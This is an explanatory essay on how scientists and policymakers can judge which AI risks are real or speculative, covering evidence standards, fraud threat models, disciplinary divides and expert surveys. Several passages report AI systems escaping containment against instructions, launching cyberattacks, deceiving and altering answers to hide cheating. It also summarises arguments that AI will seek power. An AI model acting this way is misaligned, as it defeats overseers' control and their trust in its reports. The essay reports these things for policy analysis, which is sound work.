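# How scientists and policymakers can work together to tell real AI risks from speculative ones

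## What makes an AI risk real or speculative

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and code, answering questions, making images and, increasingly, carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. More than a billion people now converse with one every week. Researchers, companies and campaigners have warned that these systems could cause many harms, including fraud with cloned voices, job losses and human extinction. Some of these harms already have victims, others have appeared only in laboratories, and a few are only theoretical. Governments have to choose which warnings to act on, and the experts who advise them disagree about which risks are real and which are speculative. Part of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "speculative" to mean different things.

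### Risk, and three meanings of "speculative"

Risk has a fairly settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research involving over 100 experts, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. If we multiply the two, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million injuries counts as much as a thousand certain injuries.

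Risk managers often plot risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher (2023) do this for several AI risks in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They rate human extinction through runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and biased decisions by AI systems as extremely likely but less severe. They offer these placements as illustrations, and another analyst could change every one. The grid also doesn't show the quality of the evidence, so readers can't tell whether a rating of "unlikely" rests on decades of records or on a hunch.

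Some writers call a risk speculative if nobody has yet observed it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical essay, classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks and superhuman AI as a speculative one. It urges governments to shift their attention from the speculative risk to the observable ones.

The investor Marc Andreessen uses "speculation" in a different sense, objecting that nobody has specified and tested a mechanism by which AI would destroy humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks well-known people's arguments about AI into premises, reconstructs him as arguing that a claim without a testable hypothesis is not science, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is speculation because it offers no such hypothesis. Andreessen adds that the claim contradicts itself, because the machine would have to be clever enough to destroy the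 world yet dim enough to follow a rule blindly.

An AI system can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated well to the old spot. The experiment took place in a game, so it doesn't show that this kind of failure would cause a catastrophe.

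In everyday speech, "speculative" often just means improbable. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about such risks is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

A risk can have some of these three properties without the others. For example, nobody has observed a terrorist group creating a pandemic with the help of AI, but researchers have tested part of the mechanism. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reports studies showing that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop biological agents, though it calls the true extent of the risk poorly understood.

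Youth employment shows the reverse. The panel cites American data showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data showing effects near zero. The American fall has been observed, but it is still unclear whether AI caused it and, if so, how.

A risk can be improbable and still be real. For example, a company's finance chief might wire millions to a fraudster after a call from a deepfaked executive. The chance of this happening to any one firm in a given year is presumably small, though nobody has good figures. But this kind of fraud has already happened, and the method is well understood.

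The word "speculative" is clearest when it describes the evidence for a risk, with probability judged separately. A speculative risk is one whose case rests mainly on argument or modelling, with little or no direct observation. It may still turn out to be real. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the word in a similar way in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies of behaviours, such as deception, that might let an AI system escape human control. They rated how well each study measured what it set out to measure, how fully it covered the behaviour, and how well its results would carry over to real use. They labelled a study "speculative" if it failed on any of these counts, whatever its results. They state that their ratings are not probability estimates.

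### A ladder of evidence

Bengio and colleagues write that some AI risks now have robust empirical support, while others rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. One can rank these kinds of support by how directly anyone has seen the harm.

Documented harm is the strongest evidence that an AI risk is real, and fraud with AI-generated voices and video meets that standard. Criminals have cloned the voices of executives and relatives to trick victims into sending money. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. But victims are often too embarrassed to report the fraud, and incident databases collect cases without measuring how common they are. Documented cases can therefore establish that a harm occurs while its size may remain unknown.

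The next-strongest evidence comes from demonstrations under controlled conditions, as with manipulation by AI. In experiments, a conversation with an AI system measurably shifts people's beliefs, often at least as much as a conversation with a non-expert human does. Researchers have documented AI manipulation outside the laboratory but have not found that it is widespread. Unlike experimenters, propagandists have to find an attentive audience, and some theoretical work and simulations suggest that the cost of reaching people, and their stubbornness, will limit the damage.

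Modelling is the third rung. An example is the risk that AI agents will seek power whatever their goals. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) about agents that learn from rewards. Roughly, if an agent can either stay switched on, with many futures open to it, or shut down, with only one, then for most goals drawn at random the best future is among the many. The agent therefore does best by staying on and keeping its options open. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns agents that act optimally in an idealised world. Trained AI systems do not act optimally, and developers do not pick goals at random. How far the result applies to a given product is a matter of judgement.

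Risks on the bottom rung are supported by argument alone. The same review summarises an argument by Dung (2025) that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has four premises: people can build systems capable of it; they will build them, because rival developers cannot coordinate to hold back; some of these systems will have the wrong goals, because giving them the right ones is extremely hard; and a system with the wrong goals will try to take power, because power helps with almost any goal. There is evidence about individual premises, but nobody has observed the whole chain. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%; at 30% each, it is under 1%. Because the result varies so much with these estimates, people should focus their debate on the premises.

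Some risks can't be backed by the strongest kinds of evidence. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet and resist removal would be dangerous to run, so Uuk and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how strong the evidence on the most dangerous behaviours can get. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so that risk can't be confirmed by observing the harm itself.

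The ladder also leaves out risks that no one has thought of. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), many potential harms from the most advanced AI have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined. The paper therefore proposes a respectable method of speculation, in which analysts systematically construct bad outcomes and use them to make estimates.

### Why the labels need a date

Evidence for an AI risk can strengthen quickly, as it did for cyberattacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on the first edition of the international safety report, listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. It treated scams, bias and privacy violations as already established. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed cybersecurity among the risks with robust evidence and reported that criminal groups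 and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations.

Loss of control has moved too, though less far. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview on the AI news site Transformer, the computer scientist who chairs the international report said that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in AI models. He and his colleagues still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Seven months later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described real incidents in which AI agents had, against instructions, escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered answers to hide their cheating. These incidents fall short of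 a situation in which nobody can regain control, but they moved several behaviours that the scenario requires from the laboratory to the top rung.

More evidence can also lower a risk's rating, and sometimes it should. Under the rules of Uuk and colleagues, one moderately good study showing that AI models can replicate on their own would have been enough to rate that ability "weakly plausible". They found two studies of that quality with conflicting results, so they rated it "speculative".

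Judgements about what AI cannot do go out of date especially quickly. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, and saw no sign of the rapid improvement of earlier years. That assessment was out of date within a year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed AI development among the useful applications of AI, and recorded a rise in the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. An official who had classed a risk as speculative because AI could not do research would have had to reassess it.

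It helps to ask when a judgement about an AI risk was published and how old the systems behind it were. Uuk and colleagues, for example, published in October 2026 on models available up to mid-2025, and they warn that these models were already a generation behind.

### The evidence dilemma

Evidence often doesn't arrive in time for a decision-maker (a legislator, minister, regulator or anyone else with authority to act on a risk) to wait and see whether the case for a risk grows stronger or weaker. The evidence dilemma is that acting early may mean acting wrongly, while waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. Bengio and colleagues are concerned about early rules that do nothing, or do harm, and then become entrenched. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that once the evidence is clear, the moment for using it may have passed. How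 much evidence should suffice is a separate and more contested question.

The delay has several causes. The best systems improve from month to month, whereas major laws take years to draft and pass. Developers withhold much of what they know about how they trained their models and what went wrong. Some harms appear only once people use a system. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a regulator who saw only those scores would have missed the problem.

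### Who studies AI risk, and who decides

Researchers in several disciplines study different parts of these risks. Computer scientists test what models can do. Economists track jobs and wages, psychologists measure persuasion and dependence, and biologists and security specialists judge whether an attack would work. Lawyers and political scientists study the institutions that would have to respond, and philosophers examine the arguments for the more speculative risks.

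The officials include legislators and ministers, regulators such as the European Union's AI Office, and standards bodies. Government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, fall between scientists and officials. Companies matter too, because they produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and so make many of the decisions first.

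Sætra and Danaher describe two camps among researchers. People in "AI safety" work on long-term and extinction risks, and are mostly comfortable putting numbers on them. People in "AI ethics" work on harms such as discrimination, and many regard the choice of which risk to measure as political. Sætra and Danaher think the split is arbitrary and unnecessary, but it has still shaped the public debate.

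### How the dispute arose

The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all wrote about machines slipping out of human control. In 1965 Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known illustration, a machine that takes every resource to make paper clips and fights the humans who try to stop it. All of this was speculative, and few officials paid it much attention.

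That changed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that now employs the lead author of the loss-of-control review, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

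Critics responded immediately. Sætra and Danaher sort their replies into five objections: the risks are speculative; the warnings distract from present harms; they are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation; they would deprive society of the benefits of AI; and they feed the hype. Joanna Bryson, for example, called existential risk a "fantasy" and the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation. Only the first objection is about evidence. Even if the critics are right about the signatories' motives, that doesn't establish whether the risk is real.

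Governments responded by asking for a common body of evidence. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, they commissioned the international safety report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. Brookings notes with approval that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. The scientific work continued, however, and that year the UN General Assembly established its own panel, which published its first report in July 2026. Both reports are built around the evidence dilemma. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because Bengio, who has also campaigned for action in his own name, chairs one body and co-chairs the other.

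## Setting the question and choosing the disciplines

A minister who has read about cloned voices might ask officials whether AI will make fraud much worse. Nobody can answer that without knowing who would commit the fraud, how AI would help them, and what baseline to compare against. Before researchers can assess the worry, someone has to name the decision that depends on it, write down, step by step, how the harm would happen, and find a discipline with the methods to test each step.

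### Starting from the decision

The decision comes first because it determines which facts matter. Suppose the minister could make banks hold unusually large payments for a day. The case for doing so depends on how much fraud there is and how much of it a delay would stop, and hardly at all on whether the fraudsters used AI. But the value of a rule that makes AI developers block the cloning of strangers' voices depends on marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. If fraudsters do just as well with older tools, or can download a model the rule doesn't cover, the rule will achieve little however common fraud is.

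The next task is to write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would occur and who or what would cause it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine for cyberattacks, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method. In the simplest, amateur criminals use phishing (deceptive messages) and business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to get an employee to send money) against organisations with money or valuable data. In the most advanced, a highly capable state steals secrets with malware that keeps changing its form. AI might help one of these attackers a great deal and the other hardly at all, so a single answer for all "AI-enabled cyberattacks" would mislead.

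Choosing the scenarios involves judgement. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference. This saved effort, but it means we can't use one of their main results, that AI added risk in seven of the nine scenarios, to estimate what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

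### Splitting the threat model into links

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. The chance of success can be broken down further by step, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails.

Here is how this works for email fraud, using invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each target 200 firms a year. Half of their messages get past the spam filter, 2% of the employees who receive one believe it, half of those employees make a payment, and in a fifth of those cases the fraudster withdraws the money before the bank can stop it. Each attempt's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1%. That makes 200 successful frauds a year and, at £50,000 each, a loss of £10 million.

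Now suppose AI lets each fraudster target twice as many firms and write messages that fool 3% of readers, up from 2%. The loss triples to £30 million. If the banks then halve the share of cases in which the money gets out, the loss falls to £15 million. A laboratory test of AI-written messages could detect the rise in the share of readers fooled, but it would not measure the other numbers.

Attackers can also switch techniques. A fraudster whose email fails can phone instead, using a cloned voice. Murray and colleagues allow for this by counting some steps as successful if any one of several techniques works. Blocking one technique then reduces the total loss by less than that technique's success rate would suggest.

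Once the model is in pieces, it becomes fairly clear whom to ask about each one:

| Link | Question for the fraud case | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can an AI system write the message or clone the voice? | Computer science |
| Persuasion | Do employees believe it more often than a human fraudster's message? | Psychology |
| Adoption | Which criminals use AI, and for what? | Criminology |
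| Scale and loss | What limits the number of frauds, and who bears the cost? | Economics |
| Response | Who is liable, and would a new rule change anyone's behaviour? | Law |

### What each discipline supplies

Computer scientists can measure what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues relied on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. Neither tests social engineering, which means manipulating people, for example by talking an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for this, so their estimates for phishing partly extrapolate from skill at hacking, which is a serious weakness in the scenario closest to everyday fraud. Uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had, could help fill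 the gap.

Capability tests also can't show whether criminals use the capability, which criminologists study by observing criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Criminals used it mainly in business that was already heavily automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Unskilled newcomers got little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts already met their needs. They also valued the forums for company and status as much as for technical knowledge, and an AI tutor wouldn't provide that company or status.

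These findings change how one should read the estimates from Murray and colleagues, which describe what could happen if every attacker in a scenario had full access to AI and made full use of it. The forum posts suggest that adoption among small-time criminals was far from complete in early 2026. However, Hughes and colleagues left out organised crime groups and states, which have more money and skill to adapt new tools.

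The same paper shows why it helps to keep each discipline to its own link. Hughes and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which AI breaks out of containment and takes over other systems "seem to be science fiction", because publicly available models had not shown that they could do this. The escapes that Bengio described later that year made this remark about capability outdated, but the paper's evidence about what forum members were doing is still useful.

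Economists ask what would stop a type of fraud from growing. Hughes and colleagues use a model by Anderson and colleagues that treats cybercrime like a start-up business. A new scheme needs the right conditions to begin, then has to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to scale up, and clear bottlenecks. It also needs defenders to be weak. Eventually it reaches saturation, for instance because too many criminals are competing for the same victims. One common bottleneck is dull administrative work, such as laundering the proceeds and dealing with customers. If AI automates that work, it could increase fraud more than better-written emails would. Saturation, however, would limit the increase. In the invented example, doubling the attempts doubled the loss, but if fraudsters are already chasing the same few careless firms, the loss would grow by less.

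Lawyers work out who pays and what the rules already cover. Fraud is a crime whether a person or an AI wrote the script, so a new offence of "AI fraud" might add nothing, and the gap might lie in catching offenders abroad. Besides self-regulation, Sætra and Danaher list insurance, law and direct government intervention as ways for a society to handle a risk. Liability compensates victims and deters carelessness. If a bank has to refund deceived customers, it has a reason to delay suspicious transfers, which would lower the last probability in the chain.

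Even a well-built model of this kind remains hard to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, reports a shortage of data on harms directly traceable to AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see the model as useful because breaking it into parts lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Converting all harm to dollars also leaves out the shame and distress of fraud victims.

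### What keeps the disciplines apart

Dividing up the work is hard in practice, partly because researchers use the same words for different things. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, count a paper as "AI safety" if it deals with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also count work on making ordinary models robust and explainable. An official who commissions "a review of AI safety" could therefore receive quite different literature depending on which definition the reviewers use.

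Standards of proof differ too. A civil court asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Scientific journals often expect a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. Within AI research, Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, against 69% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers, and evidence from deployed systems or audits was even rarer. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers.

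Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black people and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named a Black community. They had AI models classify only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any mention deeper in a paper. They also found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, or ways of controlling untrustworthy AI. This fits poorly with how the safety field describes itself, but much of that work appears in company reports and other places outside the conferences, which a review of conference papers would miss.

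Roytburg and Miller studied how AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them using safety and ethics keywords, then a language model. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then built a network linking coauthors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other in five links or fewer, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled at random.

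They also stress how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and the top 5% lay on 88%. But with the labels shuffled, the top 1% still lay on 53% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. The separation between the camps is better supported, though it isn't total, since 51% of these authors had work that matched keywords from both lists.

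Co-authorship is also a narrow measure, because researchers can read and use work by people they never write with. All twelve conferences are in AI research, so the study doesn't measure the gap between computer scientists and criminologists, economists or lawyers, which may well be wider.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments contribute to the divide. Ethics researchers say safety research takes money and attention from present harms. Safety researchers and engineers complain that ethics research produces demands, such as "justice" or "inclusivity", that nobody can turn into changes to a model.

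Career incentives are another obstacle. Officials need someone to pull existing findings together, but Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that AI researchers give surveys and syntheses less prestige than new results. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, and its call for papers didn't mention surveys. Despite all this research, very little evidence was available on the adoption link, in this case what people use general-purpose models for. Companies hold much of the relevant data, and criminologists who can't see it have to rely on forums.

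Industry also pays for much of the research. Bommasani says NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. Think tanks can have the same conflict. Brookings, which argued for putting urgent harms ahead of extinction, lists Meta as a donor and says that no donation influenced its findings. Hughes and colleagues argue that dramatic warnings help companies attract investment and can lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, so industry money may not always push researchers to play risks down. An official should ask who funded a study, whether its findings are alarming or reassuring.

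Officials can control some of this. They can give every discipline the same attacker, target and period, and ask each to estimate its own link and give the date of its evidence. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and review panels that include both technical and social scientists. Governments can also fund synthesis, as Britain did for nanotechnology, since researchers aren't rewarded for it in their careers.

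### The nanotechnology inquiry of 2004

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In 2003 it attracted excited investment and frightening stories, much as AI does now. In the most frightening, which the engineer Eric Drexler named "grey goo" in 1986, tiny self-replicating machines consume everything around them. The British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate the technology. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group, suspected that he wanted eminent scientists to declare it safe and end the controversy. But even Corporate Watch thought the result vindicated some of the critics.

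Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group. It included physical scientists and engineers, as well as the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, the occupational physician Anthony Seaton, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, and Deirdre Hutton of the National Consumer Council. One member described the problem in *Physics World* as separating "fact from fiction, and hype from hope".

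The grey goo scenario failed at its first step, because nobody knew how to build a self-replicating mechanical machine at any size, let alone one too small to see. The group found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible at the nanoscale, and found that mainstream scientists and industry had no interest in making them. It concluded that they were not a prospect for the foreseeable future.

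By contrast, people were already exposed to nanoparticles, which are very small particles of ordinary substances. Workers handled them and sunscreens contained them. For a given weight, small particles have more surface for chemical reactions, and some are small enough to get into cells. Doctors also knew from asbestos and polluted air that inhaled fibres and particles can kill, but they lacked data on the new particles themselves. In 2004 the toxicity of manufactured nanoparticles was therefore still largely a speculative risk, though each step from exposure to harm had some support. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research into their effects on health and the environment, and for regulation to control exposure. It recommended that factories and laboratories treat them as hazardous in the meantime.

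The inquiry is a good model for choosing a panel and testing each step of a dramatic scenario, but its outcome is a poor guide to what such a test would find for AI. No company was trying to build grey goo, whereas leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people. Brookings, though doubtful, described an industry consensus that such systems were only years away. The working group could also rely on well-established physics and chemistry, while nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do.

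Repeating tests is also harder with AI than with nanomaterials. Toxicologists can obtain a sample of titanium dioxide and check one another's results, but AI developers control access to their best models and replace them every few months. The near and distant risks of AI also overlap more. Grey goo had little to do with the toxicity of sunscreen, so the group could drop one without affecting the other. An AI agent's escape from containment, however, is both a security breach now and a step in loss-of-control scenarios.

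### Does studying speculative risks distract from present harms?

The nanotechnology group dealt with grey goo in a short annex, which took little away from its other work. Critics of research on extinction and loss of control think this research takes much more away from work on other AI risks. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher cite, argued that research money and attention are limited, so people have to choose their worries. Brookings similarly concluded that policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to the more urgent harms.

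This objection combines a claim about what people worry about with a claim about how institutions spend money and time. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants came from Prolific, a paid online panel, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later two experiments, they also rated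 how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

As one would expect, the doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first study those ratings rose by 0.18. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

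One result did favour the critics. In the second study, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold, and the third and largest study found no such drop. That is fairly good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, though it doesn't rule out a slower effect from years of coverage.

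*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points to the same conclusion. In its message test with 1,063 respondents, concern about AI rose when the message was about nearby harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health. Campaigns built around extinction had not mobilised the public for long. If extinction warnings hold people's attention so weakly, they are unlikely to distract people much from other issues.

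Neither study can show what happens to budgets or legislators. A survey respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a ministry that assigns ten analysts to loss of control can't also assign them to fraud. After a hearing on extinction, a legislator may care just as much about biased hiring software but have no time for a hearing on it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

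Conference papers roughly show how one institution divides its effort. According to Silva and Oduro, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7% and its yearly total rose from 318 papers to 1,213. Ethics research therefore didn't collapse as safety grew, though its share fell to 4.2% at the mainstream conferences. It might have grown faster without the competition, and paper counts don't measure grants or government staffing. Testing the claim about governments would require records of budgets, staffing and legislative time from before and after the public warnings of 2023, and an estimate of what officials would have done without them.

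Until someone does that work, an official can at least reduce the trade-off. Sætra and Danaher compare the situation to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for the end of its carbon-heavy business. Competent managers plan for both, in proportion to each risk. Threat models help because different risks can share links in their causal chains. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a company's network helps people worried about theft and people worried about loss of control. A study that only estimates the probability of extinction lacks that second use, so it competes more directly with work on present harms.

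## Collecting and combining expert judgement

Some links in a threat model have no data behind them. For example, nobody has records of how often terrorists succeed in making a pathogen with AI's help, and a government would rather act before such records exist. It can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities or ratings and combining the answers. The result can show which risks informed people take most seriously and where they disagree, but it doesn't move a risk up the ladder of evidence because it only summarises beliefs. To use it well, an official needs to know who answered, the exact wording of the question and how the organisers combined the answers.

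### A Delphi study, round by round

In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method to compare 24 AI risks, ranging from toxic content to systems that pursue their own goals. They took the list from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

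The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries by emailing people in its database, asking participants to suggest colleagues, approaching professional networks and letting people nominate themselves. Each expert needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

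In the first round, in September 2025, each expert read the definition of a risk and spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm the risk might cause in the next five years. An expert might put 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 40 on substantial, 30 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. That means a 10% chance of catastrophe and, if the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, an average severity of 3.25. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

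A rubric described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
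| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments explaining them and summaries of those comments, and could then change their own answers. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, for instance, some wrote that no current system can form goals, while others thought deceptive behaviour was already well demonstrated. The experts repeated this process in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. The survey form came with each person's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but also made keeping them the easiest choice.

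The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. It gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, centralisation of power at 18.0%, and a competitive race that leads developers to release unsafe systems at 16.6%.

Under pragmatic mitigations, the expected severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The estimated chance of a catastrophe dropped to 7% for competitive dynamics, and by eight percentage points to 9% for AI systems pursuing their own goals. Every risk stayed at 5% or higher, and five stayed above 10%. Three of these were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation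 of power).

These falls can't be attributed to a particular policy, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers. One expert may have imagined voluntary audits while another imagined binding limits on new models. The risks with the highest ratings also had the most room to fall.

For each risk, the experts mostly rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as the most responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The study set no such standard for severity, where the experts disagreed most about the chance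 of catastrophe. A headline figure such as 21.5% is therefore an average of quite different views.

### Who answers, and how the wording affects them

People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. In the two recruitment channels that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The experts also rated their own fields, and someone who works on bioweapons every day may overestimate the risk from them. But specialists may also know of dangers that outsiders miss, and we can't determine from the ratings alone which effect is larger.

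Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5%. A small change in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but people who worry about extinction are also more likely to attend an event about it.

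Surveys of the wider research community face the same problem. AI Impacts, a research group, sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies (10%). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. We don't know whether answers from the other 90% would raise or lower the estimate.

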